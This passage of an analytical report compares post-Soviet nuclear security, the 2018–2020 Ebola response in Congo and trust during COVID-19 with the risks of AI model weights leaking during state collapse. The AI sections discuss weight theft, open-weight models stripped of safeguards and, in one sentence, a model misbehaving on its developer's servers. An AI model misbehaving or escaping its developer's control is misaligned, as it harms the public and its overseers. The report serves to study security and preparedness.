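| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
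| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes (sealed) | 194 | 194 | 194 |

By the same date the program had improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and 47 biological laboratories, and had destroyed about 4,100 metric tons of chemical weapons agent.

The program ran less smoothly than the table suggests. Allison, who handled policy toward the former Soviet Union at the Defense Department in 1993, says legal restrictions and bureaucracy badly slowed the work to prevent theft until about 1995. Russian officials suspected the Americans of spying, and the Americans suspected the Russians of diverting the money. Around 2000 an official American task force found an "unacceptable risk of failure" and estimated that finishing the job quickly would cost $30 billion. Four years later, by Allison's account, the work on Russian weapons and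 material was only half done, and enough material for 44,000 bombs was still vulnerable. The United States had spent about $20 billion by 2012.

### Project Sapphire

The program's first big success with loose material came at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the Kazakh city of Ust-Kamenogorsk. The plant had made fuel for a secret Soviet submarine project, and more than half a ton of highly enriched uranium remained there when the project ended.

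Andy Weber, a diplomat at the US embassy, was the first American official to hear of the uranium at Ulba. He visited in March 1994 with Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, and they took samples. Tests showed that the uranium was enriched to about 90 percent, which is bomb grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that someone could build a bomb with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form, so Ulba had enough for about twenty bombs.

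Kazakhstan's government agreed to give up the uranium. In October, a team of 31 Americans secretly flew in with their equipment. According to the declassified *After Action report*, they found metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods of uranium mixed with beryllium, and contaminated graphite, weighing about 2,200 kilograms. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from October 14 to November 11, repacking everything into 448 containers. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes the trucks leaving the plant at three in the morning in freezing weather. Air Force transports flew the cargo to Delaware, refueling in midair, and it then went by road to Oak Ridge. Technicians there diluted the uranium to make fuel for power plants.

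RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* gives the uranium's weight as 581 kilograms. This was more than the plant's declared inventory, according to Transitions' *The Changing Nuclear Threat*. The surplus is reassuring about Ulba, but if one plant could have too much uranium without its managers knowing, another could have had too little. The Americans also found containers addressed to Tehran. RFE/RL describes unsent crates of beryllium, a metal used in warheads, while Transitions mentions empty canisters. Either version suggests that Iranian buyers knew of the plant, but neither proves that Iran was about to get the uranium.

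Sapphire worked because the danger came from physical material in one place, which planes could carry out of Kazakhstan. The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire* reports that the United States and Kazakhstan have since removed or diluted another 210 kilograms.

### What thieves took

The IAEA set up a database in 1995 to help governments share information about nuclear smuggling. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) counts 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Few of these had anything to do with bombs, since the database also covers industrial and medical sources. Of the 290 cases of trafficking or malicious intent up to 2019, 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in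 2019*.

The largest seizures were in 1994. Police seized about 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in St. Petersburg in March, and another 2.7 kilograms in a parked car in Prague in December. In August, German officers at Munich airport caught a passenger from Moscow with 363 grams of plutonium, though German intelligence had helped set up the sale. None of these seizures yielded enough material for a bomb, and even all the seized uranium combined would have been far too little.

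These numbers are a minimum. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) notes that the 145 participating countries report voluntarily, and a country can report only what it knows about. Where records were as poor as Ulba's, an insider could have taken small amounts for years without the loss showing up in them.

### Why the worst did not happen

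The best explanation for why the warheads stayed secure is that the Soviet military kept functioning after the state collapsed. The Arms Control Association's *Inheriting the Bomb*, a review of Mariana Budjeryn's history of Ukrainian disarmament, quotes Budjeryn's comparison of the military to "an exoskeleton from which the political body had suddenly slipped out." Officers still obeyed orders from Moscow. They had moved all the tactical weapons in Ukraine to Russia by May 1992, only five months after Nunn–Lugar began, so the program can have done little to help.

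Specialists disagree about how firm this control was. According to the official American history, which the Cato Institute quotes, Moscow held the authority to launch throughout. Budjeryn largely agrees. In her account, the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked for a button that would block a launch, but his engineers could not make one. That left him able to stop a launch only if the general in charge of the missiles chose to consult him. But Ukrainian officials told Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the talks, that any launch would also require Kravchuk's order.

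Accounts also differ on who guarded the warheads in storage. Budjeryn suggests that a directorate of the Russian defense ministry controlled the sites. Retired Russian officers told Pifer that Ukrainians had sole custody, and that Moscow was comfortable with this because the officers on both sides had served together and trusted each other. Polina Sinovets doubts that all the tactical weapons had electronic locks against unauthorized use. The Russian general responsible for warheads said that some of Russia's own forces lacked such locks until 1993.

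If Pifer's Russian sources are right, the safety of hundreds of warheads depended for a time on old friendships between men who now served different countries. This very narrow kind of social cohesion, within one profession, survived the end of the state that had created it.

The chain of command does much less to explain why so little uranium and plutonium disappeared, since civilians looked after most of it. Allison and Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory at the time, both give most of the credit to the professionalism and patriotism of nuclear workers. Hecker (2023) argues in *Epilogue* that American and Russian weapons scientists achieved more than their governments because they understood the danger and came to trust each other through joint research. Both men took part in the effort they praise, but it is hard to explain otherwise why very few of the thousands of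 people who could have stolen material did so, even when they went unpaid for months.

Foreign money mattered more as the 1990s went on. It paid for removing highly enriched uranium from the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan and for installing fences and alarms, and it gave Ukraine a reason to surrender the nuclear weapons on its territory. It came too late to explain what happened in the first three years after the collapse, which were probably the most dangerous.

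Stolen material was also hard to use. A thief needed a buyer, and to make a bomb the buyer needed people who could design one and several times more uranium than anyone is known to have offered. Many of the thieves police caught had no buyer and were discovered because they went looking for one.

It is impossible to say how much of the outcome was luck. The uranium at Ulba sat behind weak security for years while Iran was looking to buy material nearby. Russia and Ukraine also quarreled over the weapons without fighting. If the Russian army had split into warring factions in 1991, orders from Moscow might have had no effect.

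Fragmentation made this danger harder to manage, mainly by ruining state capacity. Guards went hungry because the treasury was empty, not because citizens hated one another. As Hecker says, the collapse also greatly reduced the chance of nuclear war between the superpowers, though it raised the chance that someone would use a single stolen weapon. Later hostility ended the joint work he describes, as both governments stopped their weapons scientists from meeting after the Ukraine crisis began in 2014.

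### Why model weights are harder to contain

If a country with a leading AI company broke up as the Soviet Union did, the lessons of 1991 would apply only by analogy. The analogy is weakest in that model weights can be copied. A good inventory can reveal a theft of uranium because less is left behind, but copying weights leaves the original file untouched. Project Sapphire was possible because the uranium could be accounted for and flown out of the country, whereas no one could be sure of having removed every copy of the weights.

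Cheney's arithmetic also changes for model weights. Keeping 99 percent of 25,000 warheads means losing 250, which is terrible but limited. Suppose 20 sites each hold a copy of the same model, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping it safe. The chance that at least one copy leaks is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18 percent. One leak is enough, because whoever has the file can make as many more copies as they like, much as anthrax, unlike uranium, can be grown from a small sample.

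*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by attacksurfaceai, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3 on the usual five-level security scale, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues devised at RAND, an American research organization. That should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not attackers with greater resources, such as the best state hackers. Simpler failures happen too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that outsiders got into a restricted model in April, apparently by guessing its online location. A developer can cut off this kind of access, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer.

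The unpaid Soviet scientists have a closer counterpart in AI researchers, who carry training methods in their heads. RAND found in 2026 that such knowledge is harder to protect than model weights because it is spread among so many people. A collapsing government would have trouble keeping these researchers. Paying their salaries, as foreign donors did for scientists in Moscow, might be one of the more useful things outsiders could do.

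### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Much of this technology is already public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, monitor its users or ban them, and that users can remove its safeguards. Attackers were already using cheap open-weight models in the autumn of 2026.

The danger depends on how far public models lag behind guarded ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on hacking tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects a research group's estimates of the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

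| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers tune their models for those tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged the leading open-weight model of mid-2026 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI says its figures do not show whether open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

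Even the longest estimate is under a year. If the gap stays about the same, perfectly securing a model would keep its abilities from becoming widely available for some months, whereas a well-guarded store of uranium can stay out of reach for decades. AISI sees those months as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses first, using the closed models. A country in turmoil would probably waste much of that time.

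Hardware is the main remaining obstacle for someone who has the weights. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even compressed to four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten data center chips with 141 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, but many can rent it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

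Running a model once is also cheap. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 (the best open model), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro (a weaker open model). The need for compute therefore does little to stop a single misuser, but it is a much bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to run thousands of copies at once or train a new frontier model.

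Chips are more like uranium than model weights are, because they are physical, few factories can make the best ones, and an inspector can count them. If a country were collapsing, a foreign government could pay for guards at its data centers, or buy the chips and ship them out, as the United States did with the uranium at Ulba. This would limit what the country's factions could do with AI on a large scale, but it would not recover a model that had already leaked.

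## Fighting Ebola during armed conflict in eastern Congo

The Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 is a better test of how fragmentation affects public compliance than the Soviet case, because stopping an epidemic requires help from almost anyone who might catch the disease. The safety of Soviet warheads and uranium depended on specially trained soldiers, guards and scientists. Responders to the Ebola outbreak had a good vaccine and the experience of nine earlier outbreaks in the country, but they needed almost two years to end this one.

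### A large outbreak despite a vaccine

Ebola spreads through the bodily fluids of people who are sick or have died. Congo's health ministry declared the outbreak in North Kivu province on August 1, 2018, although the first known patients had fallen ill in May. *The impact of conflict on infectious disease*, a review of earlier research, lists the fighting as one reason for the delay. The virus also reached the neighboring provinces of Ituri and South Kivu. UN News reported in *DR Congo Ebola centre attacks could force retreat against the deadly disease* that more than 100 armed groups were active in the region.

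By the end of the outbreak in June 2020, the World Health Organization had counted 3,470 cases, 171 of them among health workers, and 2,287 deaths. It was the second-largest Ebola outbreak recorded up to that time (WHO, 2020). About half of the deaths occurred outside an Ebola treatment center, often where patients could infect relatives or the staff of an ordinary clinic.

The vaccine had no license when the outbreak began, but a trial in Guinea had shown that it worked. Teams used it for ring vaccination, which means vaccinating all of a patient's contacts and then the contacts of those contacts. *Ebola Outbreak Response with Ring Vaccination* notes that protection in the Guinea trial appeared from about the tenth day after vaccination. Symptoms can take up to 21 days after exposure to develop, so quick vaccination can still protect some people who have already been exposed. Someone vaccinated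 three days after exposure has protection by about day 13. If the team arrives a week later, protection starts at about day 20, when most people who were going to fall ill have already done so.

Other outbreaks give a rough idea of how much the vaccine and the fighting mattered. The 2026 figure, from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is for a rarer species of the virus.

| Outbreak | Vaccine | Armed conflict | Cases |
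| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Africa, 2014–2016 | Only in a late trial | No | More than 28,000 |
| Équateur province, western Congo, 2018 | Yes | No | 54 |
| Eastern Congo, 2018–2020 | Yes | Yes | 3,470 |
| Congo, mainly the east, 2026 (to December 2) | None licensed | Yes | 12,550 confirmed |

Équateur is the most useful comparison because it had the same national government and the same vaccine in the same year. If Congo's poverty and weak central state were the whole problem, the outbreak in Équateur should have gone badly too. But the two outbreaks differed in important ways besides the conflict. Responders in Équateur had less of a delay to make up and fewer crowded towns to cover, and the state had even less control in the east than elsewhere. West Africa also shows that an outbreak can become enormous in peacetime.

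### How an attack interrupts the response

WHO recorded about 390 attacks on health facilities in Congo in 2019, up to early December. The attacks killed 11 health workers and patients and injured 83, according to Healio's *WHO concerned about potential rise in Ebola cases following attacks* (2019). Insecurity Insight's *Attacks on Health Care During the 10th Ebola Response* (2020), which covers the whole outbreak and also includes threats and abductions, lists 483 attacks, with 25 health workers killed and 27 abducted. Most of the people at risk were local. Only 17 of the 277 health workers who reported threats were foreign staff.

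These attacks did harm far beyond the people they hit. To stop Ebola, responders have to find each patient early, isolate them, list everyone they may have infected, and check on those people for three weeks. Vaccination teams work from the same lists. When an attack makes the roads unsafe, all of this work stops. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, told reporters in November 2018 that responders return to a backlog of people to trace and vaccinate, and that in the meantime the virus has infected people they could have protected (TimesLIVE, *Current Ebola outbreak is worst in Congo's history*, 2018).

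WHO published unusually detailed figures for one such interruption, in November 2019. After several days of unrest in Beni, reports of possible cases fell from about 400 a day to between 120 and 150. In nearby Oicha, teams were following only 15 percent of listed contacts. Then, on the night of November 27, gunmen killed a vaccinator and two drivers at a responders' camp in Biakato Mines, and others killed a police officer at the Ebola office in Mangina. WHO evacuated staff from Biakato and suspended most work there.

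Suspected cases in Beni very probably did not really fall by two thirds within a few days. People had stopped reporting them, or nobody was there to take the reports. An apparent lull in April 2019 also reflected only interrupted surveillance, according to a report at the time by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service. An attack can therefore make an epidemic appear to shrink while it is getting worse. People infected during the gap go unrecorded, as do the people they infect. Some attacks also drove confirmed patients out of treatment centers and into areas that responders could not enter.

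Short interruptions mattered so much because, until August 2019, each patient infected only slightly more than one other person on average. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases. If each patient infects 0.9 others, the tenth round of infection, about five months later, would have 35 cases. If each infects 1.1 others, it would have 259. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a slightly slower response can turn a shrinking epidemic into a growing one.

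### Measuring the effect of violence

Wells, Pandey and colleagues (2019), in *The exacerbation of Ebola outbreaks by conflict*, tested whether this happened. They made a timeline of violent events, studied local conditions before and after each one, and combined this with case counts in a mathematical model of the epidemic from April 30, 2018, to June 23, 2019. In the model, how quickly patients were isolated and how much vaccination protected the population as a whole both changed notably with unrest and violence. That protection depends on reaching the right people in time as well as on how good the vaccine is. Their main finding was that violent events reversed the course of an epidemic that was otherwise declining.

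*Evaluating the risk of conflict on recent Ebola outbreaks* compares the risk of reported Ebola cases in each place at times with and without conflict, so permanent features such as bad roads cannot explain the difference. In Congo, conflict was associated with 1.88 times that risk. In Guinea the figure was 1.98, though the country had only a small outbreak in those years and was not at war.

*Dynamics of conflict during the Ebola outbreak* (Kraemer, Pigott and colleagues, 2020) found conflict data less useful. General measures of conflict helped identify regions that would have long-term difficulties, but offered little insight into how transmission changed in the short run. The two results are probably compatible, because a gun battle between militias in the hills may not affect the response at all, whereas a single arson attack on a treatment center can stop it for days.

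A rise in Ebola cases also leads to more attacks, because it brings in more responders who can be targeted. Insecurity Insight found that attacks peaked between February and May 2019, when teams were stepping up their work in Butembo and Katwa because cases there had risen. This effect must explain some of the statistical link between violence and Ebola. It is better established that violence interrupted the response, since WHO could count the missed contacts.

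### Why people distrusted the response

*Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak* (Vinck, Pham and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 961 adults in Beni and Butembo in September 2018, a month after the outbreak was declared. The researchers picked 30 small neighborhoods at random in each city, then 16 households in each neighborhood and one adult per household. Only 31.9 percent of respondents trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and even fewer trusted the national government. The survey also found that 25.5 percent did not believe the outbreak was real. Nearly half believed at least one false claim about it, such as that someone had invented it to make money or to destabilize the region.

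People with little trust, or with false beliefs about the outbreak, were less willing to accept the vaccine or go to a formal clinic. The published summary gives an odds ratio of 0.22 for accepting the vaccine and 0.06 for seeking formal care, most likely for people who believed misinformation. If 80 percent of other people would accept the vaccine (odds of 4 to 1), a ratio of 0.22 would mean that about 47 percent of people who believed misinformation would accept it (odds of 0.88 to 1). The exact values are somewhat doubtful, because the stated margin of error for the vaccine ratio runs only from 0.21 to 0.22, and a survey of 961 people can't normally be that precise.

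Overall, 63.3 percent said they would take the vaccine. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* reports another survey from about the same time, in which 85 percent across North Kivu said they would, so distrust may have been concentrated in the cities that Vinck and colleagues chose. WHO's records show that 99 percent of the people whom teams identified as eligible received the vaccine, but that figure probably excludes people who hid from contact tracers.

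Vinck and Pham's later polling suggests that opinion could change. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that acceptance in Beni rose to 82 percent as new cases fell to near zero, while in Butembo it was only 38 percent and infection rates stayed high. This fits the idea that trust stops epidemics, but two cities are not much evidence, and Beni had new cases again that November. Testing whether distrustful societies generally do worse requires comparisons between countries, such as those researchers later made for COVID-19.

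Much of the distrust had understandable causes. Since 2014, armed men had massacred hundreds of civilians around Beni, and neither the army nor UN peacekeepers had stopped them. But within weeks of Ebola's arrival, foreigners came with vehicles and money. The Communication Initiative's *Institutional Trust and Misinformation in the Response to the 2018-19 Ebola Outbreak* mentions that this contrast undermined support for the response.

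The presidential election made matters worse. In December 2018 the electoral commission, citing Ebola and insecurity, postponed the vote in Beni and Butembo until March, after the winner was due to take office in January. Both cities were opposition strongholds, and more than a million people in the area had no say in choosing the president. The next day protesters in Beni went to government buildings and then to an Ebola transit center, where frightened patients were waiting for test results. Ghebreyesus (2018) said that teams in the city could not vaccinate or trace contacts that day.

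The response also deserved some of its bad reputation. Insecurity Insight describes managers who demanded a share of workers' pay, and an investigation in which 50 women accused aid workers of sexual exploitation and abuse. Responders hired armed escorts from the army and from armed groups at very high prices. Anecdotal evidence suggests that armed groups pressed responders to pay for protection and that refusal led to attacks. Hiring escorts may have kept some staff alive, but it also gave armed men an income that would end with the epidemic.

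*On the coloniality of global public health* objects that surveys like Vinck and colleagues' encouraged a story in which Ebola's victims were to blame because they held false beliefs. If ignorance is the problem, radio messages might fix it, but they won't do much for someone who already knows what Ebola is and has seen a neighbor pay a bribe for a job with the response.

The outbreak is also evidence against the idea that a shared threat unites people. Anyone could catch the virus and nobody could gain a military advantage from it, but politicians still blamed their rivals for it.

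### How the outbreak ended

New cases fell from more than 100 a week in April 2019 to between seven and ten a week in November. Attacks remained frequent, so peace cannot explain the improvement. WHO says local leaders, communities and survivors played a central role, helping spread information and care for others. After attacks in Butembo that spring, Ghebreyesus and WHO's regional director for Africa met political, business and religious leaders there, and WHO said it had begun to adjust its response. In July, Congo's president put Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a Congolese virologist who had investigated the first known Ebola outbreak in 1976, in charge of the national effort.

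Responders also made it easier and more worthwhile to seek help. They opened 25 transit centers for people with suspected Ebola, some of them located so that patients had less far to travel. In August 2019, a trial identified two treatments that greatly improved survival, especially for patients who came in early. Before that, families had seen relatives enter treatment centers and die there, which gave them little reason to go.

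The vaccine also made a large difference, despite the interruptions. *Vaccination strategies for Ebola in the democratic republic of Congo* estimates that ring vaccination prevented about 54 percent of potential cases in Beni and 63 percent in Butembo and Katwa, though the uncertainty is wide. By November 2019 the response system could also withstand an attack. WHO had counted 3,304 cases on the day before the Biakato attack, and the total rose by only 166 in the remaining seven months of the outbreak.

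The distrust outlasted the outbreak. When Ebola returned to Ituri in 2026, people burned treatment centers and threatened responders almost immediately. *How mistrust emerged in real time in the Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Park, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that residents now accepted that Ebola was real, but many thought responders were exaggerating it or even spreading it for money. The paper traced this partly to memories of corruption in 2018–2020, which videos and AI-generated content on social media helped revive.

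### Lessons for AI incidents

The closest match is an epidemic that someone started with AI's help, though responders might not have a vaccine ready.

Congo is only an analogy for other AI incidents, but in those too, a technical remedy can fail if it doesn't reach the people who need it. A software company might fix a flaw that AI-assisted hackers are exploiting, but a hospital that distrusts the company or the government may not install the update. Investigators may also need a lab's staff to talk to them, just as contact tracers need families to cooperate. If reports of AI incidents fall sharply during a political crisis, officials should suspect that people have stopped reporting them, as people stopped reporting Ebola cases in Beni.

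But some AI incidents, such as a model misbehaving on its developer's own servers, can be handled without the public's cooperation, and many computers install security updates automatically. Responders to an AI incident may also have less time. Ebola takes a week or two to pass from one person to the next, which gave responders in Congo months to win back some trust. Malicious software can spread around the world within hours, so any trust the response depends on would have to exist beforehand.

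## Trust, polarization and deaths from COVID-19

The surveys of trust in Beni and Butembo covered two cities in a war zone, whereas COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months. Researchers could therefore compare societies with high and low trust, and supporters of rival parties who lived under the same government. They mostly found more infections or deaths where people had less trust, but it is harder to tell how much of the difference trust caused.

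### Comparing 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They used infection estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle, rather than reported cases, because a country that tests few people finds few infections. The institute combined deaths, hospital records and reported cases with surveys of antibodies in people's blood, and corrected for deaths that governments had missed. By these estimates, there were 433 infections per 1,000 people worldwide, with national figures ranging from 1 in China to 988 in Afghanistan.

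The researchers then adjusted infection rates for background conditions including season, population density, national income and altitude. They adjusted the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, for conditions including age, income, body weight, smoking and air pollution. Finally, they checked whether the adjusted rates were related to 28 other features of each country, one at a time. They measured trust in other people as the share of World Values Survey respondents who said they could trust most people, and used that survey and a Gallup poll to measure trust in government.

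Both kinds of trust were associated with lower infection rates, as was low corruption, though less strongly. Neither kind of trust was related to the fatality ratio. The age of the population explained nearly half of the variation in that ratio. State fragility, populism, economic inequality and trust in science were not significantly associated with either outcome.

Bollyky and colleagues estimated how many infections more trust might have prevented, assuming that trust caused the difference in infection rates. If trust in government had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark, which ranks at about the 75th percentile, there would have been 12.9 percent fewer infections worldwide, or about 377 per 1,000 people instead of 433. With at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, there would have been 40.3 percent fewer (uncertainty range 24 to 51 percent), or about 259 per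 1,000. The two reductions can't be added together, because the calculation treats each kind of trust as independent of the other.

It makes sense that trust would matter for infections and not for the fatality ratio, because whether people catch a virus depends on what their neighbors do, while their survival depends more on their age and medical care. But the institute estimated many of the infections from deaths, using a modeled fatality ratio, so a ratio that was too high would make the infection estimate too low, and vice versa. Bollyky and colleagues ran several checks, including one that used only places with antibody surveys, and the link with trust held in nearly all of them.

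### Why well-prepared countries did badly

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for pandemic preparedness and Britain second, but neither did well against COVID-19. Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between a country's score and its adjusted infection or fatality rate, and WHO's evaluations of preparedness were no better at predicting these rates. The Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored poorly but kept both rates low.

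These scores mostly measure resources such as laboratories and emergency plans. A country can have both and still have leaders who don't act on test results or people who won't stay home. Bollyky and colleagues think the scores failed because they leave out poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. According to IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper, Bollyky said that Vietnam should have failed by the usual standards, but that its people's trust in their government was among the highest in the world. Vietnam had few infections early on. Surveys may overstate trust there, however, because people in a one-party state may not tell a pollster what they really think of the government.

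Part of the puzzle is statistical, because well-prepared countries tend to have older populations and to count their dead more thoroughly. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared scores on the index with excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, in 183 countries up to the end of 2021. Before adjustment for age, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths. After adjustment, they had fewer, with a correlation of −0.39 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal after adjusting for how complete each country's data were.

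Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among Britain and the larger European Union countries, the better-prepared ones had higher death rates early in the pandemic. The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 the better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

The scores may be more useful than they first seemed, but the evidence for them is weak. The 2023 result disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist*. Some of those researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 59 countries through 2024. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the team analysed rich and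 poorer countries separately. They conclude that the index mainly reflects wealth and strong institutions. A similar index for AI could easily have the same problem.

The findings on state capacity also conflict. Bollyky and colleagues found no link between government effectiveness and either infections or the fatality ratio. In the 2023 data, however, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with excess deaths, stronger than the −0.37 for public confidence in government. These are simple correlations that don't adjust for income, but they are a reason not to attribute the effects of competent government to trust.

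### Republicans and Democrats in two states

National averages can also mislead about individuals. Even if trusting countries had fewer infections, trusting people within each country might have been no safer than their neighbors. Inferring individual differences from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy, and researchers can avoid it by studying individuals.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, did this for Florida and Ohio. They matched 538,159 deaths from 2018 to 2021 with 2017 voter records, which showed the party people had registered with (Florida) or whose primary they had voted in (Ohio). They used the deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many Republicans and Democrats in each age group would have died in each county each week without a pandemic. The table shows how far actual deaths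 exceeded that estimate.

| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Gap, adjusted for age and state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The periods are split at the date when every adult in both states became eligible for a vaccine. In the nine months covered by the second row, about 1,258 Republicans and 1,181 Democrats died for every 1,000 deaths expected in each party. The gap was widest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost vanished in those with the highest rates.

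This design rules out several explanations that are hard to rule out in comparisons between countries. The voters lived in the same two states and under the same federal government, so differences in national wealth or state capacity can't explain the gap. The pandemic also couldn't have influenced which party they belonged to in 2017. If Republicans had been less healthy to begin with, they should have had more excess deaths in the first year as well.

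The main weakness is that Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone died of. They also could not adjust for race, income, health insurance or existing illness, any of which might have mattered more once the Delta variant arrived in the summer of 2021. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was mostly in Ohio, and in Florida it was not statistically significant. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had more excess deaths. An earlier version of the study, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz's *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the later gap at 10.4 percentage points rather than 7.7, so its size depends a good deal on the data and method.

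*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* compared counties across the country and found a different pattern in the first year. From October 2020 to February 2021, before most people could get a vaccine, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones. The two findings may be compatible. Refusing a vaccine mainly raises a person's own risk of dying. But when many people in a county ignore masks and distancing, their neighbors of both parties are also more likely to catch the virus, so a comparison of Republicans with Democrats would miss much of the harm.

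This evidence doesn't prove that hatred of the other party caused any deaths, because voters may just follow leaders they like. In Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro played down the virus, municipalities that gave him more votes had higher peaks of excess deaths (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024, *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*). Polarization probably makes the harm worse, because people who distrust the other side are less likely to accept its corrections when their own leaders are wrong.

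### How much of this did trust cause?

Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for income but tested trust separately from corruption and inequality, which both tend to be high where trust is low. Some of the apparent effect of trust could therefore be an effect of bad government. Charron, Lapuente and Rodríguez-Pose (2022), in *Uncooperative society, uncooperative politics or both?*, tried to separate the two by comparing excess deaths in 165 European regions during the first half of 2020, adjusting for life expectancy, income, population density, hospital beds and the quality of regional government. Regions with more trust, whether in institutions or in other people, still had fewer excess deaths. This is about the closest anyone has come to comparing societies with similar state capacity but different levels of trust.

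Charron and colleagues also tested polarization, which they measured as the difference in trust between people who supported the government and people who didn't. It was only weakly related to deaths, and only in some versions of the analysis. At least in that first wave, low overall trust seems to have been worse for a region than trust divided along party lines.

Geography also makes it harder to isolate the effect of trust. Iceland, one of the most successful countries at limiting deaths, has a trusting population, but it is also an island that can control who arrives. Charron and colleagues got much the same results after adjusting for islands. They could not fully adjust for luck, such as the virus reaching Lombardy and Madrid before most other places.

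The course of the pandemic could also have affected trust. Some of the trust surveys used by Bollyky and colleagues took place as late as 2021, when governments that had handled the virus well might already have gained trust as a result. But bad outbreaks could raise trust too. *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021) used a Dutch survey from March 2020 and argued that people rallied around their institutions as cases climbed. Charron and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which trust rose that spring. This gives some support to the argument that a shared threat unites people, though only for the first weeks. Such a rise would also have hidden part of the benefit of trust, by making hard-hit countries look more trusting than they had been before the outbreak.

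Using surveys from before the pandemic avoids the problem. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used Americans' survey answers from 2002 to 2018 and still found fewer COVID-19 deaths where people trusted each other more.

Other studies are harder to interpret. *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality* found that, among 213 countries, those with more unrest over COVID-19 in 2020 had more excess deaths. Crowds may have spread the virus, but a bad outbreak and a long lockdown also give people more reason to protest. *Does Government Trust Matter?*, a 2025 analysis of wealthy countries, linked trust in government to fewer deaths. But it also linked masks and public information campaigns to more deaths, most likely because governments turned to them when deaths were already rising.

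Some low-trust countries did well. Only about one in twenty Filipinos told the World Values Survey that they could trust most people, yet Bollyky and colleagues identified the Philippines as one of the countries with low rates of infection and death. Its government imposed one of the world's longest lockdowns and had the police enforce it. Charron and colleagues suggest that force can partly replace trust, though with drawbacks. A government must resort to curfews if it doesn't trust its citizens to work out for themselves how to be careful. Spain's chief epidemiologist defended closing Madrid's playgrounds by saying that he could not post a police officer at every corner of every park.

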